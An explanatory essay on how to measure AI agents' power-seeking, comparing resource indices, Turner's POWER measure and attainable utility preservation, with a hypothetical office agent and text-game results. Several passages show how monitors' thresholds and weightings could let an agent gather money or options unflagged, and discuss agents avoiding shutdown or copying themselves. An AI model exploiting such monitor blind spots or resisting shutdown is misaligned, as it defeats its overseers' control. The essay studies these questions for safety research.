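Multiplying makes most sense for resources that are useless without each other, such as the login and the map of the company's systems. Adding makes most sense for resources that can replace each other, such as cash and machine time the agent could rent. A budget and a set of contacts are in between, since each is useful alone but more useful with the other.

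Multiplication is particularly misleading near zero. An agent with no contacts scores zero however much money it has, so it could take the whole \$100,000 without triggering the monitor. If it then gained one contact, its score would jump from 0 to 0.224, and the monitor would flag the new contact.

### What the Human Development Index pays for a year of life

The Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) doesn't measure power, but it shows what can happen when designers switch from adding to multiplying. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas. If $I_L$, $I_S$ and $I_Y$ are a country's scores for the three, then

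$$H_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(I_L + I_S + I_Y), \qquad H_{\text{new}} = (I_L \times I_S \times I_Y)^{1/3}.$$

UNDP switched to the second formula in 2010 because adding let a high score on one dimension fully make up for a low score on another.

The current method appears in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, and income per person from \$100 to \$75,000. UNDP takes the logarithm of income because it expects an extra dollar to do less for people who already have more. Benin, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of \$3,806, scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.515. (UNDP still adds the two measures of schooling within the education score, because it wants children's enrolment to be able to make up for adults' lack of schooling.)

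The formula implies a price for a year of life, namely the extra income per person that would keep the HDI constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For small changes, with income $Y$ and life expectancy $L$, the rates are

$$\text{multiplying: } \frac{Y\ln(Y/100)}{L-20}, \qquad \text{adding: } \frac{Y\ln 750}{65}.$$

For Benin, the rate is about \$340 a year if we multiply and \$388 if we add. The gap is much wider in poorer countries, because $\ln(Y/100)$ shrinks towards zero as income falls to the minimum.

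Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the 2010 version of the index, which had slightly different ranges, valued a year of life at \$0.51 in Zimbabwe, \$5.51 in Liberia and about \$9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised average income by 52 cents would have raised the country's score. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Switching to multiplication lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) adds that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

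UNDP's researchers objected that the HDI is not a complete measure of welfare, so its rates don't express what anyone values. Ravallion replies in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011) that the index still implies those rates, and that its users should know them. This seems right, and it applies equally to an index of power. If a company's monitor counts a contact as worth \$5,000, it will flag actions based on that rate, even though the company may deny that it values contacts that way.

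Other critics objected to the rankings rather than the exchange rates. Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi complained that multiplying made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, answered for UNDP that the question was whether the method made sense, not which region it favoured. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that the alternative Ravallion recommended had more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. Someone who tests a power index only by checking whether the most powerful agents rank highest could easily miss a bad exchange rate.

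### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual choice, but it's hard to find an argument for them. Ravallion calls the HDI's equal weights an arbitrary judgement and notes that 20 years of public debate had not changed them. He also shows that equal weighting in the UN-backed Multidimensional Poverty Index has a strange implication, which is that preventing a child's death reduces poverty as much as replacing a dirt floor, providing cleaner cooking fuel and supplying some basic household goods, such as a radio or a bicycle, combined.

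Statistics can supply weights instead. The World Bank's governance indicators give more weight to sources that agree, on the assumption that they are measuring the same underlying quantity. Ravallion points out that this makes sense only if all the components reflect one thing. Money and friendship are useful to an agent partly because they do different things, so a low correlation between them would be no reason to ignore either.

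Changing the weights in an index can move one country many places even when the rankings as a whole change little. Designers often cite that overall similarity as evidence that the weights hardly matter. When the World Bank tried another weighting of its index of how easy it is to do business, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the old ones, but one country fell from about 50th to 80th. In another index with 20 social indicators, Luxembourg ranked anywhere from 3rd to 113th depending on the method, though Ravallion thinks some of those methods were implausible.

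This defence is even weaker when the index is used to judge an agent's actions. Rich countries tend to have long life expectancies and good schools, but a single action can easily raise one resource while lowering another. When an agent spends money to win someone over, for example, the weights determine whether its measured power goes up or down.

### A power score for agents in text games

AI researchers have built a similar index for agents that play text games. Pan and colleagues' MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) contains 134 games in which the player repeatedly picks an action from a list. Its scenes carry labels for harmful behaviour and for several kinds of power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested agents on ten of these games. They define power as the ability to influence the state of the world, and calculate it as

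$$\text{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{well-being}} + E_{\text{influence}}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $k$ is the number of playthroughs, and each $E$ is the total of one kind of power over every scene in playthrough $i$. Watts stand for physical power, well-being for effects on how well the characters are doing, and influence for social influence. The researchers then scale the results so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

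Two of their agents used the same small language model from 2023, LLaMA 2 7B. One prompt told it to complete achievements and maximise points. The other told it to be a good and moral person, with instructions that included "Do not be power-hungry, greedy, or take up too much space." The scores were:

| | Plain prompt | Ethical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 100.78 | 104.20 |
| Physical | 100.00 | 100.17 |
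| Money | 102.84 | 97.09 |
| Social influence | 98.60 | 83.82 |
| Average with equal weights | 100.56 | 96.32 |
| Total in the study | 100.96 | 99.35 |

With equal weights, the ethical prompt makes the agent look less power-seeking. But it raises the well-being score by 3.42, while lowering the other three by an average of 6.79. If well-being has weight $w$ and the other three share the rest equally, the two agents tie when

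$$3.42\,w = 6.79\,(1-w), \qquad \text{so } w \approx 0.665.$$

The agent with the ethical prompt looks more power-seeking if well-being gets more than about two thirds of the weight. This threshold falls to 63% if all the remaining weight goes to money, and rises to 81% if it all goes to social influence.

That much weight on well-being would be hard to justify. The labels record how happy and well off everyone in a scene is, and the ethical prompt told the agent to value the well-being of others. The agent's higher score may therefore reflect kindness more than a desire for power. The differences may also be partly noise, since the researchers averaged only ten playthroughs per agent and give no margins of error for these scores.

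The study's own totals put the two agents only 1.6 points apart, compared with 4.2 when the four rows are weighted equally. This is probably because the formula adds raw amounts before any scaling, so a kind of power that comes in larger numbers in a game counts for more. The researchers never had to choose weights, but their formula implies them. These weights seem to vary from game to game, since no fixed set reproduces the totals of all four language-model agents in the study (the other two reasoned before choosing).

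Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent that the researchers trained purely to score points got 164.43 for well-being, 173.18 for physical power, 150.93 for money and 167.29 for social influence. Both language-model agents scored far lower on all four, so the point-scoring agent comes out as more power-seeking under any weighting.

### Counting the same power twice

Money can buy influence, so an index that includes both may count some power twice. Suppose the office agent gains control of a \$20,000 budget, and four staff members become willing to do it favours because they hope to get some of the money. In the index that adds the two resources, the budget raises the agent's score by 0.1 and the contacts raise it by another 0.1. But if the company took the budget back, the four would no longer be willing to do the agent favours.

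The designer could count only the contacts who would still help if the agent had no money. This requires knowing why people help, which they may not know themselves. It may also undercount the agent's power, because while the agent has the budget, it can get favours from all four people by letting them hope for money, and then spend the whole sum on machines. The contacts therefore give it some extra power, though probably less than four real friends would.

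Double counting can also build up over time. Suppose the agent earns \$10,000 and spends it on a staff party that wins it two contacts. An index of what the agent currently holds rises by 0.05 when it earns the money and is unchanged by the party, since the contacts count for as much as the money they replace. An index that adds up gains without subtracting what the agent spends rises by 0.1. By that measure, an agent that kept swapping money for contacts and back would seem to gain power without limit. The text-game formula adds up power over every scene, so it carries the same risk unless the labels record spending as a loss.

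CINC also double-counts, since it includes residents of large cities in both the urban and the total population. Ravallion thinks some double counting is unavoidable in any composite index. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley proposes measuring a country's net resources by subtracting its liabilities from its assets. That would account for the cost of holding resources, but not for overlap between assets.

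### Reporting each resource separately

The alternative is to report the scores separately, which Ravallion calls a "dashboard". Kitchen similarly thinks analysts should assess each domain of a state's power separately, because few kinds of power convert easily into one another. Adding works best within economic, financial and technological domains, where most things have a price. Even within the military domain, he doubts that ships and cyber weapons belong in one figure unless analysts first say what kind of conflict they expect. For the office agent, this would mean reporting cash and rentable machine time as one dollar figure, and reporting goodwill and system access separately.

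Some recent tests of AI agents assess different kinds of power separately, as the SysAdmin test does with its five judges. If a developer counted how many judges flagged an action, the count would be an index that weights the judges equally, even though their categories overlap. An agent that copied itself to a new server might score three, because the judges for self-preservation, autonomy and resource acquisition might all flag it, while an agent that seized the company's entire budget might score only one.

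A developer can't tell from separate scores which of two agents seeks more power when each is ahead on something, as with the two prompts in the text games. Ravallion quotes the economists Eric Marlier and Anthony Atkinson, who warn that a composite index "may conceal the resolution of what is at heart a political problem". If the four rows are shown, readers can dispute at least part of the choice of weights. Anyone who thinks the ethical prompt made the language model more power-seeking has to give social influence less than a fifth of the weight, and others can ask why.

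## Averaging over goals: the POWER measure

Turner and colleagues start from a range of possible goals, rather than the list of resources used in an index. Their measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do at each goal. A budget or a friendship raises an agent's POWER only if it helps with some of those goals. The measure doesn't require a dollar value for a contact, but someone has to choose the goals and the outcomes they concern, and this choice has much the same effect as setting prices.

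### From average value to POWER

For the robot with the two locking doors, a discount factor of 0.9 and three equally likely goals, attainable utility averaged 9.33 in the hall and 3.33 in the archive. Turner and colleagues call this the average optimal value. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, it is

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

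Turner and colleagues think the average optimal value needs two corrections before it can serve as a measure of power. The first is to subtract $R(s)$, the reward of the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer affect it. When the robot's goal is to be in the hall, for example, one of its ten points comes from starting there.

The average also grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the hall's average is 99.33, although the doors and locks haven't changed. Once we have subtracted the current reward, the later rewards carry the weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Dividing by this total turns the sum into a weighted average of reward per step:

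$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The robot's current reward averages 0.33 in every room, so its POWER is $(9.33 - 0.33)/9 = 1$ in the hall and $(3.33 - 0.33)/9 = 1/3$ in the archive. Neither figure changes at $\gamma = 0.99$. The hall has the highest POWER possible with these goals because the robot can reach any room from it in one step and stay there.

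For a fixed discount factor, rescaling never changes a ranking. Subtracting the current reward can change one only if the average reward across goals differs between starting states.

### What one more option adds

In their main example, Turner and colleagues give every state its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3.

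Their example also includes an in-between case, where the agent can stay in the first state but must leave the second after one step. If it prefers the second state, it can be there only every other step. The first state's POWER is $(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The pattern for $k$ lasting options is easy to derive. The best of $k$ draws is at most $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $x^k$. The average of the best draw is therefore

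$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1},$$

and the $k$-th option adds $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$.

| Lasting options | POWER | Added by the last option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |

The second option adds about 18 times as much as the tenth. A monitor that flagged any rise above 0.06 would flag only the second and third options, so an agent could go from four options to a million, one at a time, without being flagged. Gaining them all at once would raise its POWER by just under 0.2, barely more than the second option did.

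This flattening comes from the uniformly distributed rewards. With nine random outcomes available, the agent can usually find one that is nearly as good as possible, so a tenth hardly helps. Suppose instead that each goal gives a reward of 1 to one of a hundred outcomes and 0 to the rest, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the rewarded one. An agent with $k$ options then has a POWER of $k/100$, and the tenth option adds as much as the second. Tarsney (2025) calls agents with such goals "hard to please" in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

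### Money, contacts and knowledge on one scale

Suppose the office agent can either take control of a budget or win the administrator's goodwill, but not both. With the budget, it could bring about any one of nine lasting outcomes, such as renting a machine for its own programs or hiring a contractor to rewrite the sales reports. With the goodwill, it could bring about only one, a permanent account on a restricted server. Under uniform rewards, the budget gives it a POWER of 0.9 and the goodwill gives it 0.5.

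The value of a resource can also depend on what else the agent has. The server account adds 0.167 to an agent's POWER if the agent has one other option, but only 0.009 if it has nine.

POWER also handles double counting better than an index does. If the agent could use its budget to get the same account just as quickly and reliably, the goodwill would add nothing to POWER. Staff who do favours only because they hope to get some of the money also add nothing, unless they make something possible that the money alone does not.

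Only differences between these scores mean much, though, because the scale has no natural zero. An agent that the company has switched off for good still scores 0.5, since the off state has a random reward like any other. So an agent that scores 0.9 isn't "almost twice as powerful" as one that scores 0.5.

The discount factor also affects how POWER compares quick resources with slow ones. Suppose a smaller budget opens three outcomes at once, while a circle of contacts opens nine but takes 20 steps to build, and the agent has no other choices in the meantime. The budget's POWER is 0.75 at any discount factor. The contacts' POWER is $0.5 + 0.4\gamma^{20}$, which is 0.83 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.64 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Choosing the discount factor therefore determines which resource ranks higher, even if the person choosing it thinks of it as a technical setting.

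The definition has to change to account for what an agent knows, because the optimal value assumes that the agent already knows how its world works. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They suggest a variant that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows of. In their example, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings acts at random and scores 1/2 under uniform rewards. It scores 3/4 once it has learned how to reach three lasting outcomes, and 5/6 once it can find all five.

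This puts the office agent's map of the company's systems on the same scale as its budget. But calculating the score requires predicting what the agent would do if it had other goals, most of which it may never have acted on.

### Which goals get the weight

Turner and colleagues state that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be in a particular dead end, that dead end has maximal POWER. Much smaller changes to the distribution can also reverse a ranking. In the office, suppose that a goal that rewards only the server account has probability $q$, and the uniform rewards have the remaining $1-q$. The budget then scores $0.9(1-q)$ and the goodwill $q + 0.5(1-q)$. They tie at $q = 2/7$, so the goodwill leads if the server goal has a probability above about 29%.

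Uniform rewards make every outcome on the list equally likely to be the best one. This is hard to believe of an agent whose job is paying suppliers, since it gives running the payroll the same chance of being what the agent most wants as repainting the canteen. Uniform rewards still look like a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, and they have the highest entropy of any distribution on that range.

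### How finely to divide the outcomes

The budget's lead over the goodwill also depends on counting nine money outcomes and one social one. Suppose the administrator would let the agent choose among nine usernames for its account, and the modeller lists each as a separate outcome. If the nine rewards are independent, the goodwill's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the same as the budget's. With 19 usernames, it would be 0.95, higher than the budget's.

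This happens only because the goals reward some usernames more than others. If every goal gave all nine the same reward, the usernames would score 0.5, the same as the goodwill. If half of the probability went to each kind of goal, the usernames would score 0.7. A modeller can therefore correct for a lopsided list of outcomes by choosing the right distribution over goals, but must decide which differences matter and how much.

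In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers an objection of this kind from a commenter called Ofer. Ofer imagines a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the model's states include the blog, two different histories can never lead to the same state, and the diagram of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Every state then has the same POWER under independent and identically distributed rewards, whatever the student does.

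Turner replies that the modeller isn't free to choose the states. Whoever builds an agent decides what it observes and which actions it can take, and these choices, together with the environment, determine the model. In Pac-Man, for example, most goals would favour being caught by the ghost if that led to "5 googolplex" different endings that the agent could tell apart. An agent that sees ordinary game screens can't tell that many apart.

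In the comments on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a reader, Adam, objects that "the subjectivity comes from the choice of the interface". For instance, a designer could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, death and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then no longer count as seeking more power than dying. Turner answers that an agent's interface is an empirical matter. He accepts that there may be many reasonable interfaces and claims only that nothing subjective remains once we have settled the environment, the interface and the likely goals.

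This answer is good for predicting what a particular agent will do, but less helpful for comparing how much power agents have. Two agents might have the same budget and the same friends, but one sees account balances while the other sees a high-resolution video of the office. Their POWER may differ greatly because one can tell more situations apart, even though each could bring about the same changes in the company.

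Many language-model agents resemble the blog example, since they act on a growing transcript. Ofer describes a sales chatbot whose state is all the text it and the customer have written. Turner agrees that POWER is constant in such a model, and sees no problem with that, because nothing the chatbot writes can expand or restrict its ability to write more. (If someone could shut it down for saying the wrong thing, the branches would no longer all match, and POWER would vary.) But a company can't use a measure that stays the same whatever its agent writes to find out whether the agent has gained control of a budget. The company has to describe the office in other terms, such as budgets, accounts and machines, and the level of detail it chooses for each helps set the exchange rates.

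### How strongly each goal counts

Multiplying all the rewards in a reward function by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so we can't tell from an agent's behaviour which scale is correct. But the rescaling does change POWER. In the robot's world, the archive and the workshop each had a POWER of 1/3. If success at the archive goal earns 10 per step instead of 1, the archive's POWER becomes 10/3, while the workshop's stays at 1/3.

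One remedy is to put all goals on the same scale, but there are several ways to do this, and the choice can change how agents' POWER compares. Suppose there are three outcomes and two equally likely goals. Only the first outcome satisfies one goal, while the second and third satisfy the other equally. If we give each goal's best outcome a reward of 1, an agent that can reach only the first outcome has a POWER of 0.5, and so does an agent that can reach only the second. If we instead make each goal's rewards add up to 1, the second and third outcomes get 0.5 each under their goal. The agent that can reach only the second outcome then has a POWER of 0.25, half that of the other agent.

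Economists found the same difficulty in the theory of flexibility. For someone who knows exactly what they want, a set of options is worth as much as the best item in it, so combining two sets can't produce anything better than both. Kreps, whose choosers are unsure of their future tastes, let the combined set be strictly better than either part, since each part may contain something that the other lacks. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009), the economist Philipp Sadowski builds on this work. He writes the value of a set $A$ in Kreps's representation as

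$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\max_{x\in A} u_s(x),$$

where each $s$ is a possible future taste, $\mu(s)$ is its probability, and $u_s(x)$ is the utility of item $x$ to a person with that taste.

POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes and courses of action in place of items. Kreps derived his formula from assumptions about how people choose, while Turner and colleagues proposed theirs as a definition.

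Each taste contributes $\mu(s)\max u_s(x)$ to the total. If we double its utilities and halve its probability, the contribution is unchanged:

$$\frac{\mu(s)}{2}\,\max_{x\in A} 2u_s(x) = \mu(s)\,\max_{x\in A} u_s(x).$$

The probabilities then add up to less than 1, but multiplying them all by the same number restores the total without changing any ranking. For example, suppose two goals are equally likely and each runs from 0 to 1. The ranking of sets of options is the same as it would be if the first goal ran from 0 to 2 with probability 1/3 and the second still ran from 0 to 1 with probability 2/3. Saying that two goals are equally likely therefore doesn't settle how much each one counts, because that depends on both probability and scale, and we can't work out the two separately from how options are ranked.

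Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, showed how much one can recover from a person's choices. They extended Kreps's framework by letting people choose among sets of lotteries, which provides more information than choices among sets of plain items. They proved that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique, and so is the way the person combines them. According to Dekel and colleagues, the number of tastes can even serve as a measure of the person's uncertainty about the future. (Their model also covers people who prefer to commit themselves, such as a dieter who would rather not have cake in the house. POWER leaves no room for this, because an extra option can never lower a maximum.)

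But as Sadowski notes, neither Kreps's model nor Dekel and colleagues' model can separate a person's beliefs from their utilities, so the probabilities remain unknown. Someone who pays a lot to keep the cake option open may think they will probably want cake, or may think this unlikely but expect to want it badly if they do.

For a single person, more data can separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, add observations of what people later pick from the sets they chose. If someone picks cake 30% of the time and correctly foresaw this, their probability of wanting cake is 0.3. We can then infer how much they care about cake when they want it from what they were willing to give up to keep it available. Ahn and Sarver prove that the two kinds of data together fit only one set of probabilities and one set of utilities.

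It's hard to see how to do the same for POWER. A developer might be able to get the probabilities by estimating how often training produces an agent with each goal. But those goals belong to different possible agents, and no single agent makes the earlier choice between sets on behalf of all of them. There is no equivalent of the person who pays to keep the cake, so someone outside has to decide how much one agent's success counts against another's.

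### What holds for most distributions

Because POWER depends on the distribution over goals, Turner and colleagues look for comparisons that hold for most distributions. They take any distribution, shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions give each of two states more POWER than the other. They prove that if the courses of action open from one state include a copy of those open from another, after swapping the labels of some states, the state with more options has the greater POWER in at least as many versions as the other. This holds for every discount factor and every starting distribution with bounded rewards.

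The proof pairs each distribution under which the goodwill gives the agent more POWER with one under which the budget does. The second distribution is made from the first by swapping the reward of the server account with that of one of the nine money outcomes, and swapping the rewards of the two states in which the agent has just acquired the resource. The budget then gives more POWER because it serves the swapped goals at least as well as the goodwill served the original ones. Different distributions have different swapped versions, so at least as many distributions favor the budget as favor the goodwill.

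When rewards are independent and identically distributed, shuffling changes nothing, so there is only one vote and the budget can't lose it. The budget therefore has at least as much POWER under any such distribution, including but not limited to the uniform one. At the other extreme, start with a goal that rewards only the server account. Its shuffled versions each reward a single state, and ten of them reward one of the lasting outcomes. Nine of these favour the budget and one favours the goodwill. (The rest reward states that the agent only passes through, and produce ties.)

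This improves on choosing one distribution and hoping it's right, but the result still depends on how we list the outcomes. If we list the nine usernames separately, the same kind of goal produces a nine-to-nine vote.

Counting every shuffled version of a reward function equally is itself a weighting. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely to arise than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

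Even if most distributions put state A above B and most put B above C, the full ranking of A above B above C may hold for only a minority. Turner and colleagues point out that the distributions that put A above B need not be the ones that put B above C. If each comparison holds for 60% of distributions, both may hold for as few as 20%.

Many pairs of resources don't meet the theorem's condition. Suppose each of the nine money outcomes has a 10% chance of failing because suppliers sometimes don't deliver, while the administrator always does. The agent with the budget can no longer guarantee any outcome, so its options don't contain a copy of what the goodwill offers. Its POWER under uniform rewards is still 0.86, but the theorem doesn't rank it against the agent with the goodwill. Tarsney ranks some further cases using relations between sets of lotteries, but these leave other pairs unranked.

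### From possible goals to actual agents

The same paper includes theorems about which actions are best for most reward functions. In many models shutdown is a single dead end, and avoiding it is best for most goals if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. However, the best action can lead to a state with less POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with 2/3. The alternative is the best choice with probability 2/3, because for most goals the state with more POWER is a detour.

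*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to agents that don't act optimally, as long as changing their goals or training can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

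Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about how a real agent will behave from shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap these numbers, we get a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffled versions that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He also notes that more power in this sense is compatible with any aim, including saving the whales.

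Tarsney partly defends the symmetry assumption. He argues that treating all the shuffled versions alike is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, and that some conclusions about power follow from it. But he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

Thorstad's robbery example matters less to someone who wants to measure what an agent could do, whatever its goals. A bank can reasonably ask how much damage an honest employee could cause. But the weights must then express how much each goal matters to the person measuring, rather than how likely the agent is to have it, and there is no obvious reason why shuffled goals should all matter equally.

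Another of Thorstad's examples is also a problem for POWER as a measure. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Thorstad thinks that defenders of the theorems must either accept this, which would mean developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. He has some sympathy with the second reply, but thinks it undermines the argument about shutdown, which also relied on counting states.

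Turner's answer about Pac-Man suggests that he would accept the first option for an optimal agent if the agent could tell the states apart and prefer some to others. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent in Dreamland with a thousand ways of counting sheep would then have a POWER of 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the agent that controls the budget. If all the ways of counting sheep had the same reward, its POWER would be 0.5, the same as if the company had switched it off.

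## Penalising changes in attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) scores actions instead of states, and uses a short list of goals instead of a distribution over goals. It penalises an agent for any action that changes how well the agent could achieve the goals on the list. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the method because designers often give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. But breaking the machine makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a range of goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the right one. Taking over a budget also changes an agent's ability to achieve many goals, so the same penalty can serve as a measure of power-seeking.

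### From attainable utility to a penalty

The designer chooses a set of reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, called the auxiliary set, in addition to the agent's task. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the most reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for the same quantity if it did nothing for one step first, an action known as the no-op. The penalty adds up the differences, ignoring their signs:

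$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The method then divides the penalty by a scale term $C$, such as the sum of all the attainable utilities after the no-op, and subtracts a multiple of the result from the task reward $R$:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda\,\frac{P}{C}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strict the penalty is. The agent maximises $R_{\text{AUP}}$ and never has to pursue the auxiliary goals themselves.

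Suppose the office agent has two auxiliary goals, one for controlling money and one for having the administrator's trust. If it does nothing, its attainable utility is 100 for the money goal and 1 for the trust goal. Taking over a small budget raises the money figure to 110, and breaking a promise to the administrator lowers the trust figure to 0.5. The penalties are 10 and 0.5, and dividing both by the total of 101 gives 0.099 and 0.005. If both actions earn the same task reward, the agent will prefer to break the promise.

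### One divisor or several

Dividing every penalty by the common total can't change which of two actions has the larger penalty. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write AUP as a weighted sum of changes in value and show that every goal has the same weight, one divided by the common total. One unit of reward for trust therefore counts as much as one unit of reward for money, so the designer sets the exchange rate between them by choosing the units.

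Turner and colleagues included the divisor because the units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times larger, and the divisor cancels this out, but it can't cancel a change to the scale of one goal alone. If the designer scores trust on a scale a hundred times larger, action B lowers the trust goal from 100 to 50 and the common total becomes 200. The penalty is then 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, so the agent prefers A and takes the budget.

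Dividing each goal's change by that goal's own baseline would fix this, because the units cancel. A would then score $10/100 = 0.1$ and B would score $0.5/1 = 0.5$. This makes B the worse action, although it was the better one under the original common divisor.

But with separate divisors, the scores depend on where each scale has its zero. Suppose both goals also give a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 10 to every attainable utility but doesn't change which policy is best for either goal. A now scores $10/110$, or about 0.09, and B scores $0.5/11$, or about 0.05, which reverses their order again. A score is also undefined if the goal's baseline is zero, as it might be for an agent that nobody trusts yet.

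Another option, from Turner and colleagues, is to divide the penalty by the penalty for some mild action. Adding a constant to the rewards then makes no difference, because it cancels out of every change. A designer could also do this separately for each goal. If an ordinary email changes the money goal by 1 and the trust goal by 0.1, taking the budget is worth ten emails and breaking the promise is worth five. If the email changes the trust goal by only 0.01, breaking the promise is worth fifty. The choice of mild action still sets the exchange rate, but people can at least argue about whether an action matters as much as fifty emails.

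The common divisor makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In the gridworlds Turner and colleagues tested on, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equals the divisor, so a task reward of 1 becomes $1 - \lambda$. As expected, agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching the goal, even though the auxiliary goals were random and the gridworlds differed.

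### Which goals go on the list

As with POWER, listing similar goals separately gives them more weight. If action B would disappoint 20 colleagues and the designer lists a trust goal for each, B's penalty rises from 0.5 to 10, the same as the penalty for taking the budget.

Resources that help with none of the listed goals don't affect the penalty, so the office agent could learn how every system in the company works without incurring a penalty, unless this changed how much money or trust it could get. Swapping \$1,000 for a favour that is equally useful for a goal also adds nothing to the penalty for that goal.

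Turner and colleagues mostly generated goals at random rather than choosing them, with each goal giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. This puts the goals on the same scale, but a resource's weight then depends on how many states the designer's model distinguishes, as it does for POWER under uniform rewards. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback.

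The choice of goals might not matter much if attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough for good behaviour in one of their tests, and took this as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated. A broken machine, for example, hinders many goals at once. But the correlation is least likely to hold when an agent trades one resource for another, since spending money to win trust makes some goals easier and others harder. The choice of goals can then easily determine the size of the penalty.

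### Gains and losses

AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues developed, penalises only losses, and counts states the agent could reach instead of goals it could achieve. Let $\rho(x;y)$ measure how easily an agent in state $x$ can reach state $y$, from 0 if it can't get there to 1 if it is already there. If $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline state and there are $N$ states in all, the penalty is the average loss:

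$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\ 0\big).$$

In the world with the two locking doors, a robot that leaves the hall for the archive can no longer reach the hall or the workshop. If we ignore how long each journey takes, it has lost access to two of the three rooms, so the penalty is 2/3. Now suppose a robot locked in the archive finds a way to open the door and can lock it again. It has gained access to two rooms and lost access to none, so the penalty is zero.

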